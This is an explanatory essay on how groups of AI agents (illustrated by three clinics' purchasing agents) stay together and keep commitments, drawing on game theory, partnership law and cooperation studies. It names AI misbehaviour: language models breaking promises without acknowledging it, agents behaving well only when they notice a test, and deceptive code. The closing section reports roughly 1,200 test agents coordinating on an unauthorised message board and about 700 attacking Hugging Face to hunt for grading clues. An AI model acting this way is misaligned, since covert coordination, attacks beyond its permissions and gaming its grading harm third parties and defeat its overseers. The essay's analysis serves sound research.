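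The clinics could instead charge members for leaving. Under an equal split of the 100, A and B gain 80 − 66.67 = 13.33 by leaving together. An exit charge of at least 13.33 on the pair removes that gain, and nobody pays it if it keeps them from leaving. The agreement would have to impose the same charge if A and B expelled C, since that would also leave them with 80 to share.

A higher charge also makes less equal splits stable. If any pair that leaves is charged t, each pair must receive at least 80 − t to stay, so a single member can take up to 20 + t.

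| Charge on a departing pair | Largest stable share for one member |
|---|---|
| 13.33 | 33.33 |
| 30 | 50 |
| 80 | 100 |

At 13.33, only the equal split is stable. At 80, A could keep all the savings and B and C would still gain nothing by leaving.

### Groups that last anyway

A group with an empty core may still hold together. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, analysed the choices of 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could split the points between themselves and leave the third with nothing. The core was empty because each of the three pairs would need at least 12 points to have no reason to leave, which makes 36 in total, but counting each player's share once for each of their two pairs gives only 24. Yet 57.8% of the agreements included all three players.

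Players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, although all were people. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from smaller payoffs in the deals they joined, and less than a third came from being excluded. The gap was similar when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, as A, B and C do. Real AI agents may bargain differently, but the result suggests a member can stay in a group and still get a poor share.

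*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a group might last. Under the core, A and C can leave and immediately collect 80. In Heitzig's model, they must first cancel their existing agreements. Suppose A and B formed a pair, then admitted C and split the extra 20 equally among the three. A and B now get 46.67 each, and C gets 6.67. A and C could both do better as a pair, for instance with 50 for A and 30 for C. But A would first have to cancel its agreement with B, which would also end the wider agreement built on it. A would then have no agreement with anyone, and B and C might form the next pair.

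Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everyone lasts once the members reach it, even if any one of them can cancel it. Three members will almost surely reach it. It is still an open question whether larger groups can form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. Heitzig assumes that members can make side payments of any size and correctly foresee how negotiations will go, and that the gains available to each subgroup stay the same. A new supplier with a better offer for A and C could therefore upset an agreement that would last under these assumptions.

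Fast negotiation may make agreement harder. If the clinics take a month to reconsider an offer, refusing it costs them a month's savings. AI agents that reply within seconds lose almost nothing by refusing, so each can hold out for a larger share. Heitzig treats negotiation at this speed as the most demanding case.

Language models may also leave groups when they have little to gain. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 models from 2024 sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. The result counted as stable if no agent would switch teams on its own. That happened in 41.8% of episodes when the agents only stated a preference, and in 73.2% when the prompt told them to compare the teams' skills, likely results and coordination costs.

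The longer prompt also made the agents more consistent. When asked to compare the same two teams again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time, up from 64%. In one unstable episode, an agent with inconsistent preferences kept joining and leaving the same team. Newer models may be more consistent. But Guo and colleagues' main test would not detect the clinics' problem, because no buyer gains by leaving on its own when the three split 100 equally.

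### What a departure takes from the group

A member that leaves takes its money and future orders with it. Suppose the joint buyer has promised a supplier at least 300 boxes a month until December, and each clinic takes 100. If C leaves in April, the buyer is 100 boxes short every month. If each clinic took 150 instead, A and B could still meet the minimum without C.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar pattern among language-model agents that had to reach a shared contribution target. When one agent stopped contributing in the last round, groups whose other members had contributed exactly their fair shares often failed, while groups that had contributed extra could absorb the loss. The agent was still a member, but its departure would have caused the same shortfall. A reserve protects a group in both cases, though it reduces the savings that made the group worth joining.

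When C leaves, the joint buyer also loses its mandate to order for C's clinic, but its contract with the supplier continues. A and B must find another clinic to take C's boxes, pay for gloves they don't need, or break the contract. Without that contract, they might have been glad to see C go, because each of their shares of the savings would rise from 33.33 to 40.

Whether the joint buyer is still the same agent depends on what remains after C leaves. A large company can have new shareholders every day because those who leave sell their shares to others and the company keeps its assets. C's clinic could sell its place to a fourth clinic in the same way. If the joint buyer kept its records, contracts and standards for choosing gloves, a supplier could reasonably treat it as the same agent. If it stopped caring about quality as soon as C left, the supplier would be dealing with a different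 buyer under the old name. A group can therefore be one agent even if its members are free to leave, as long as its goals don't depend on any one member staying.

### Threats that nobody carries out

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a disappointing organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. C uses voice when it argues for better gloves at the joint buyer's meetings. The other members have more reason to listen if C can leave.

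A threat to leave can change how the group divides its savings even if nobody leaves. Suppose C's clinic is in another town, so a pair that includes C saves only 60. A and B still save 80 as a pair, and all three together still save 100. The pairs now need 80 + 60 + 60 = 200, which is exactly what the group can provide, counting each member's share twice because each belongs to two pairs. The only stable division gives A and B 40 each and C 20. C gets less because A and B could save 80 without it, though the group's accounts would show no record of anyone leaving.

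Threats can also distort votes. B might promise to stay only if the joint buyer uses a faster carrier, and A and C might agree even though both think that carrier is too expensive. The threat gives B more influence, although each buyer still has one vote. A supplier that modelled the joint buyer as a single agent would find that the buyer cared more about speed whenever B received a good offer elsewhere. To predict the joint buyer's orders, the supplier would need to know about B's alternatives, which is evidence that the group is working as three agents bargaining with each other.

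Easy exit can weaken voice as well as support it. Hirschman worried that the members who cared most about quality would leave first, and the organisation would lose its best critics. If C leaves over bad gloves, A and B may never fix the problem. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had generally assumed members who felt no loyalty could leave without effort or expense, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. For AI agents, exit may be more expensive than voice. C can write a detailed complaint in seconds, while leaving could cost its clinic a deposit and the discount. But if complaints take so little effort, the other members may ignore them unless C can also credibly threaten to leave.

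### Free exit, exit at a price and no exit

The best argument for free exit is that it protects members from exploitation. If A and B voted to take 50 each and leave C with nothing, C could offer A 60 to form a new pair and keep 20 for itself. A member could also leave a group that had begun to harm people, without the others' permission.

Free exit also helps agents find groups of the right size. In a worked example from Guo and colleagues, two agents produce a value of 0.21 together, but adding a third lowers the total to 0.07 because the extra coordination takes away more value than the third agent's skills add. Bullard, a Google DeepMind researcher, likewise suggests in the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* dividing agents into several teams according to the skills each task requires. However, free exit also means that a group may break up at any time, so nobody can plan around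 it.

Exit at a price lets a member leave if it gains enough to cover the charge. Climate agreements show why a group might charge for leaving. A country that leaves still benefits from other countries' emission cuts, and early models with free exit predicted that only two or three countries would join. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States left the Paris Agreement. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) find in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that a cost of leaving can make larger agreements stable. They justify the cost by the harm to the remaining members, who may have to run the agreement with fewer contributors.

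Full compensation for that harm has a drawback in the clinics' case, because it would keep the group together even if A took all the savings. Suppose A and B must pay C everything it loses when they leave. If C's share is x, they have 100 − x inside the group and would have 80 − x outside it after paying C, so leaving costs them 20 whatever x is. The same calculation applies to the other pairs. The members therefore need to agree on a fair division before they agree to compensate one another, or else set a lower charge for leaving.

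American partnership law also lets partners leave at a price. Most states have adopted a model law, the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, which the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Establish the Uniform Partnership Act* prints with official comments. Under section 602, which is in Iowa's code as *Partner's power to dissociate*, a partner may leave "at any time, rightfully or wrongfully". According to the official comment, a court cannot order the partner to stay, but a partner who leaves wrongfully must pay for the damage. Leaving is wrongful if it breaks an express term of the partnership agreement, and usually also if it happens before the end of an agreed period.

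An exception covers partners who leave within 90 days after another partner's wrongful departure. The Maine Legislature's comment uses the example of a partnership that loses its main supplier of capital. Similarly, if A placed most of the orders and left early, B and C should not have to pay to leave what remained. Software that charges members for leaving could include the same exception, but a simple program that seized every leaver's deposit would punish B and C for A's decision.

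A group might bar its members from leaving because outsiders may have relied on it. A supplier might build a warehouse because the three clinics promised to order for five years. A ban would also prevent members from winning concessions by threatening to leave, and it would let the group make long-term plans. But a member that cannot leave has no protection if the others take all the savings, and it may be unable to stop contributing to something harmful. Many outsiders also need less than a ban, such as the supplier, who mainly needs someone to pay for the warehouse. The case for a ban is stronger when money cannot replace what the group promised, as when a hospital depends on the group's deliveries during an epidemic.

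### Debts that outlast membership

Partnership law lets partners leave but protects outsiders when they do. Under section 703 of the model law, leaving does not by itself release a partner from an obligation that the partnership incurred beforehand. Colorado adopted this section as *Dissociated partner's liability to other persons*, and Delaware has the same rule. The rule covers compensation for harm as well as contracts. Suppose the clinics were partners and the joint buyer lied to a supplier in March, causing a hospital to lose its gloves. C's clinic could not escape the hospital's claim by leaving in April, even if the hospital discovered the lie in June.

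A former partner is generally not liable for obligations the partnership incurs after the partner leaves. However, a supplier that makes a deal with the partnership within two years of the departure may still be able to hold the former partner liable, only if the supplier reasonably believed the partner was still a member and had no notice that it had left. The partner can file a public statement of its departure, which counts as notice after 90 days, according to the Maine Legislature's comment. Software that orders supplies every hour could place many orders in that time.

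The partners cannot cancel the debt among themselves. According to the Maine Legislature's comment, a contractual release requires the consent of both the creditor and the remaining partners. The law also treats the partnership as an entity separate from its members, so a departure does not normally change its relations with creditors. The remaining partners may be able to continue the business, but in a partnership for a fixed period, at least half of them can choose to dissolve it within 90 days of a wrongful departure, according to the comment.

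The clinics might not legally be partners, since they share savings rather than run a business for profit. They could still write these rules into their agreement. Letting clinics leave freely would then be much less risky for suppliers.

### Members that can be deleted or copied

Under the model law, when a partner dies, his estate remains liable for obligations incurred while he was a partner. A deleted AI agent has no estate unless someone has set money aside for its debts. For A, B and C, the simplest solution is for each clinic to remain liable after it deletes its agent. If an agent has no solvent principal, the group could hold its deposit until its contracts end and for some time afterwards, in case a hospital discovers a harm late. The agent's records should also stay with someone who has no reason to destroy them, because they may be needed to explain how a debt arose.

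C could also copy itself before leaving, keep one copy in the group to receive the discount and send the other to form a pair with a rival buyer. If the agreement identifies members by program, C could claim that it had never left. The clinics should therefore attach membership to a clinic and its account, with one vote, one exit charge and one set of debts for all its agents. If C did not represent a clinic and divided its money between two copies, a creditor should be able to claim against both. Otherwise C could copy itself to halve what the creditor could collect.

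A departing pair could also copy the joint buyer, including everything it had learned about suppliers. If this raised the pair's savings from 80 to 95, the exit charge needed to keep an equal split of 100 stable would rise from 13.33 to 28.33. The clinics would have to raise their deposits or agree in advance who may take a copy of the buyer and its records.

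## Keeping members to their commitments

Exit charges and deposits can stop a member from leaving, and a division of the savings that is in the core removes the reasons to leave, but a member that stays can still cheat. A, B and C have different goals, so each needs some reason to believe that the others will keep to the agreement.

### Why a promise is not enough

The example starts with just A and B, which have promised each other to buy gloves only through the joint buyer. Each then gets a private offer from another supplier. A buyer that turns its offer down saves 1 less but adds 2 to the other's savings, because the larger joint order gets a bigger discount. If both accept, each saves 1. The table lists A's savings first and B's second.

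| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the agreement, A saves 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If B breaks the agreement, A saves 1 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. Either way, A saves 1 more by breaking the agreement, and so does B. Both therefore break it and save 1 each, although they could have saved 2 each by keeping it.

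A promise doesn't change any number in the table. B also learns little from it, since A would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. The promise matters only if breaking it has consequences, or if A values keeping its word at more than the 1 it would gain by breaking it.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep their promises. They put nine models in six games with three to five players, told each model what it and the others had publicly promised, and let it choose its action privately. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Not all of these breaches were treacherous, because the researchers had assigned the promises and breaking some of them did the group no harm. But in games with only two options, the models took more than 70% of their chances to gain by breaking a promise. In most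 cases, they did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking one.

### Programs that read each other

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other exactly how they will decide. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a program to a shared computer, where each program can read the other's code before it acts. A and B could both submit a program that keeps the agreement if the two programs are identical and breaks it otherwise.

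The two programs match, so each buyer saves 2. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and breaks the agreement, which leaves A with at most 1. Neither buyer can gain by changing its program alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. This arrangement needs no court or deposit, because each program carries out the punishment itself. But the buyers must be able to see each other's complete code and be sure that the programs they saw are the ones that run.

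Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in any game with any number of players. It can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, A and B could submit a program under which B always keeps the agreement and A breaks it 40% of the time. A would save 2.4 on average and B only 1.2, but B would have no reason to change its program, since it would save at most 1 if it did.

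This rule fails unless the two programs are identical. If B's programmer adds a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, the texts no longer match and both programs break the agreement. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a rule that depends on what the other program does. With a small probability e, A's program keeps the agreement without checking anything. Otherwise it simulates B's program playing against it and copies what B's program does.

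If B submits the same kind of program, the simulation of B's program may simulate A's, which may simulate B's again. The chain eventually ends because each program has a chance e of cooperating without running a simulation. With e = 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that answer, so both buyers keep the agreement.

A program that always cheats does badly against this rule. It saves 3 with probability e, when A's program cooperates without looking, and 1 the rest of the time:

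3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e

If e is below one-half, B's program saves 1 + 2e on average by cheating, which is less than the 2 it would save by keeping the agreement. With e = 0.1, cheating saves only 1.2. Cheating occasionally doesn't help either. If the program keeps the agreement with probability p, it saves 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)p on average, which is highest when p is 1. A lower e reduces the gain from cheating but makes the chain of simulations longer.

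In another approach, A's program looks for a proof that B's program will keep the agreement with A, and keeps the agreement only if it finds one. If B's program does the same, each program's choice depends on the other's, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves this problem. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs keep the agreement. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and keep the agreement, so the theorem applies and the proof does exist.

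*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and several proof-based programs also cooperate with one another. A and B could therefore write their programs separately and even choose different methods.

### When the program is a neural network

These results are hard to apply to agents that run on large language models. A neural network's code consists mostly of numbers, perhaps billions, and reading them all may not reveal what the network will do when a supplier offers it a discount. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. They consider simulation more practical because it only requires running the other program.

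But simulation also has limits with language models. A can simulate B accurately only if A has B's model, instructions, memory and tools. In Oesterheld's theory, a program gets the same input in a simulation as in real play, so it can't tell which it is in. A real agent, however, might notice that an order is only a test, and keep the agreement only during the test. Companies are also unlikely to give rivals a full copy of their purchasing agents, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists the rarity of full transparency as an obstacle to this kind of cooperation. Partial information might still help, since programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other in the simulations in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

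A language model could also write a short program that acts on its behalf and that the other side could read. To test how well models understand such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84% when the researchers scrambled every name. The models were less accurate with programs that act partly at random, as Oesterheld's does.

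Accuracy of 88% could be enough for A and B. If A misreads honest and dishonest programs equally often, and keeps the agreement only with programs it considers honest, a dishonest program saves 0.12 × 3 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.24 on average, and an honest one saves 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. But B chooses which program to submit, and if it meant to cheat, it would choose one that A is likely to misread.

In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten rounds of play and could rewrite them after reading their opponent's previous code. Some had instructions to deceive. Only these agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how a population of agents would change if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative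 or deceptive agents. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their own score replaced both.

### Contracts that move money

If A and B can't read each other's code, they can change what cheating pays. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, study contracts that transfer rewards between agents. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects pays 1.5 to one that cooperated. With the clinics' numbers, this gives:

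| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A breaks it | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by keeping the agreement, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 has this effect, and nobody pays if both buyers comply. This works even if both buyers stay as selfish as before, and it needs no outside money.

A contract could instead dictate what each agent does, but such a contract can be hard to write. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of Cleanup, a game in which somebody has to clear rubbish. To dictate actions, a programmer would have to spell out how to clean, while a contract with transfers can reward an agent for cleaning and let it work out how. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) adds that agents may have to specify an action for every situation they could face, and spend effort writing a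 contract each time.

A transfer works only if somebody can observe the breach and collect the money. If the clinics discover a private glove order only half the time, a payment of 1.5 costs a cheat 0.75 on average, which is less than the 1 it gains, so the payment would have to be above 2. The clinics could ask suppliers to report orders, or compare the gloves in each storeroom with the joint buyer's deliveries.

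The contract must also describe what the members want. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and book a useless trip. Similarly, if the clinics' contract covers only gloves ordered by A, a second agent at A's clinic could order them without breaching it. The paper suggests using AI agents to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for ways to comply that the parties would not accept.

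Contracts can also help members at other people's expense. The clinics might bind themselves to boycott any supplier that sold to a fourth clinic. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better cooperation between agents may harm those outside the agreement, including people who are less able to use such tools.

### Deposits

A contract doesn't deter a member that can't pay or expects to avoid paying. The clinics can address both problems by collecting a deposit in advance. A deposit can also help when members are unwilling to punish each other. If A breaks the agreement, B may overlook it because B needs A's orders, and A may count on that. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) points out that a program can seize a deposit automatically, whether or not anyone would gain from the punishment. In its design, the deposit also stays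 locked for some time after a member asks for it back, so a member can't cheat and immediately withdraw the money.

Somebody still has to establish that a breach occurred. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes one procedure. The company that provides an agent registers a promise and puts money in escrow. Software records what the agent does, and the company publishes digital fingerprints of the records so that others can detect later changes. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond. A verifier checks the records against the fingerprints and rules on the claim, and the escrow program pays if the user wins. The program allocates money to claims in the order users file them, so later claimants may have to wait if the money runs out. The procedure also depends on complete records, because the verifier would find nothing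 wrong if A placed its private order by a route that the software doesn't record.

Larger deposits don't always make members more honest. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that money in a deposit could have earned a return elsewhere, and that an agent loses this return for as long as it stays honest. Suppose a deposit of 100 costs A 2 a month in lost income, and A values money next month at 99% of money today. The lost income is then worth 2 / 0.01 = 200 to A, while cheating would cost it only the deposit of 100, so a larger deposit makes cheating more attractive. If the lost income were 0.5 a month, it would be worth only 50, and a larger deposit would make cheating less attractive. The clinics could reduce the problem by paying interest on deposits.

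### Reputation and punishment

Members that expect to deal with each other again may not need a contract. Suppose that after each month there is an 80% chance that A and B will trade for another month, and that both stop cooperating for good once either cheats. If A keeps the agreement, it can expect to save 2 a month for an average of five months, or 10 in total. If it cheats at once, it saves 3 in the first month, then 1 a month while neither cooperates, for an average of four more months, or 7 in total. Cheating saves A more only if the chance of another month is below one-half.

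When A and B deal repeatedly, B can punish A for breaking an agreement, and B only needs to observe how A treated it. Reputation lets buyers that A hasn't met punish it too, by refusing to cooperate if A has a bad history, but they need a reliable record of how A treated others. An agent that can return under a new name escapes this punishment. Even an agent that must keep its name may still cheat, because a good reputation can increase what it gains from a single betrayal. *Tempting the Agent* finds that deposits can sometimes reverse this, so that agents with better reputations have more reason to stay honest.

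The members could also fine cheats directly, but each would prefer to leave this to somebody else, because fining a free-rider helps everyone but costs the agent that does it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. In its experiment, each agent had 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. In every round, agents could join a group that allowed fines or one that didn't. Models trained to reason at length tended to become free-riders.

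Fines worked no better in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). The opportunity to punish supports cooperation among people in such games, but it produced no gain among language models of any size tested. The models tended to punish the members that contributed most. This wasn't revenge, because agents punished more in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next, and the models with the strongest tendency to punish high contributors showed it in the first round, before anyone had been fined. The clinics would therefore be unwise to let A, B and C fine each other freely. They could instead leave fining to an outside institution that has access to the orders, follows published rules and doesn't pay for the fines itself.

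### How language models use these mechanisms

Early language-model agents were poor at sustaining cooperation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. Even the best model kept the resource from running out in less than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to sustaining cooperation.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

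One mechanism was a mediator, which resembles the clinics' joint buyer. Each player can let the mediator decide for it, under rules the mediator has already published. For example, the mediator might cooperate for everyone if all the players delegate, and defect for those who delegate if anyone does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player then never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and saves 2 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too. The mediator only needs to observe who has delegated, and it enforces the agreement by making those players' moves.

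In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a calculation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

| Mechanism | What the players or mechanism must observe | Who enforces | Average result | After less successful models decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nobody | 7% | 2% |
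| Repeated play | A partner's earlier moves | The partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | A new partner's earlier moves | Later partners | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation with longer histories | Also the moves of its past partners | Later partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | Who has delegated | The mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments | Each player's move | The game's rules | 80% | 100% |

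In theory, every mechanism except perhaps the simpler form of reputation can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, so the large differences in results probably reflect how well the models used each one. Reputation did especially badly. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and more information about the past made the results slightly worse. A group of AI agents that relied on public ratings might therefore cooperate much less than its designers expected.

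Contracts, which the models wrote themselves, did best. Each player proposed a contract, the players voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice to players that defected. The game tracked every move and collected every payment, so the experiment shows that models can choose and respond to good contracts when enforcement is perfect.

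The clinics may find it harder to write a good contract than the players in these small games did. A might order ten times as much as C, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that language-model agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings. The paper studied contracts ranging from ordinary language to code.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent may break an agreement because it prefers to, or because it is unable to keep it. B might promise to warn A about every price change without having a tool to send the warnings. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that agents can't keep because of how people have deployed them. Seizing B's deposit would not give B the missing tool, though it might lead B's clinic to provide one.

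*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in experiments with language-model agents. The agents agreed on efficient contracts when the future was fairly predictable, but lacked competence when it was uncertain. They then often agreed to terms that they could not satisfy or that did not benefit both sides, and did worse than simple rules of thumb. They also frequently broke contracts that were easy to satisfy, to make extra profit.

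*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) more directly separates agents' inability to do the work from their failure to help others. Its agents had to request information from one another and send it when asked, and they lost nothing by sending it. In one version, software answered every request perfectly, so an agent that did badly was failing at its own part of the task. In another, software made the requests and the agents only had to answer them. Several models did almost perfectly in the first version but did not benefit from the second, which suggests that they could do the work but didn't help the others, although they had been instructed to cooperate.

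Explicit instructions about when to ask and what to send helped the less competent models, while a small bonus for sharing helped the uncooperative ones. Hiding the other agents' progress had mixed effects.

Agents that exhaust a shared resource in GovSim may be greedy, or they may not have worked out what will happen if everyone takes as much as they do. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that tells the agents how much each can take before the resource starts to shrink. If an agent takes less after reading this, poor foresight was probably at least part of the problem. If it takes just as much, a clearer explanation probably won't help, and the group may need a penalty.

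### A test with real temptation

In most of these experiments, the agents played for points in games with a few simple moves. To find out whether A would keep an agreement when it had something real to gain by breaking it, the clinics would have to test A during ordinary purchasing. They would first have A place several months of orders through the joint buyer with no private offers. If A made mistakes during that period, later breaches might not be deliberate.

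A and B would then negotiate their own agreement, since an agent may treat its own promises differently from ones that researchers assign to it. In the repeated games in *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents make their own promises and write private plans. The clinics could also use private plans to distinguish a promise that A never meant to keep from one that it abandoned for a better offer.

Next, a real supplier would send A private offers of different sizes, without telling A that this was a test. Some would arrive when A had reason to think that nobody could trace the order, and others just before the agreement ended, when A had little future business to lose. The clinics could compare agents with no extra rules, agents whose prompts tell them to keep agreements, and agents under an outside institution that checks orders and collects penalties. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares the same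 three arrangements in its study of collusion between simulated firms.

The size of the offer that got A to cheat would help show why it had kept the agreement until then. Under a contract with a penalty of 1.5 and a 50% chance of detection, a purely selfish buyer would keep the agreement only if cheating would gain it less than 0.75. If A started cheating at about that point, the penalty was probably what had kept it honest, and the clinics would need to raise the penalty whenever suppliers made better offers. If A turned down even an offer worth 5 that it believed nobody could trace, it was keeping its word for some other reason.

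The clinics would need to see A refuse many times, because language models can respond differently to the same offer. If A turned down all of 300 independent offers of a given size, the clinics could be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1 in 100 such offers. They would have to repeat the test after an update to A's model.

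## Twelve hundred agents on a message board, July 2026

The best-documented group of AI agents so far formed without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a series of cybersecurity tests and intended each agent to work alone. Many of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved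 ran on one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Hugging Face, the victim, could see much less. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, which could mean one agent or many. On 16 July it still did not know which model was responsible. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face therefore lacked both thin and thick identity, since it could neither name the people behind the agents nor tell one agent from another.

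### How the investigators read the records

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. These helpers made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers worry that this made the group look better coordinated than it was, and they could not rule out that the helpers lied.

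OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many of their thoughts. The investigators searched the transcripts for team structures but had little time to read the results. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more certain than any account of which agents led others.

### A request for help

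The first message on the main board asked for ideas about a task its author had found impossible. Such tasks were common. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the instructions require. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents with impossible tasks wanted a general way to get a passing grade anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI would grade them.

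The agents never explicitly agreed to form a group. The agent that wrote the first message apparently thought the others had discovered messaging independently. According to OpenAI's report, as cited in *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), unauthorised communication usually began as external memory (notes an agent stores outside itself), not as an attempt to reach anyone.

Later experiments suggest that such a group starts easily. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recreated only the first step, with half the agents unable to finish their tasks. Agents began asking for help on a shared board after one configuration line listed it, although nobody had assigned them the board. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this possible "crude evidence" that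 such training could increase unwanted coordination. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the real agents had been trained this way for certain cases, so a general habit of helping, as well as a shared aim, may have contributed to the group.

### Coordinators, owners and recruiters

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had posted it, but a much larger budget. The new agent called itself PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the rest of the name). The earlier agent sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE became a leading coordinator. It reasoned that it should build a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

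While PHASEONE was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators became busier, though these estimates are rough. The agents it chose often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

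Other agents directed the attack itself, dividing it into "lanes" that newcomers could join. Owners took charge of a project or a shared resource. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run risky experiments for the group.

The agents also developed conventions to avoid interfering with each other's work. They wrote HOLD to ask others to pause or leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call off an action. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner, the only one allowed to replace it, was silent. A teammate with a copy wondered whether breaking that rule was worse than leaving the file missing, and recalled how another agent had handled an emergency. The teammate then announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

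### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group only if the agent running them was willing to fail its own task. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to go ahead. In another case, an agent tried something that might crash it for good and never reported back. The others warned against repeating the test.

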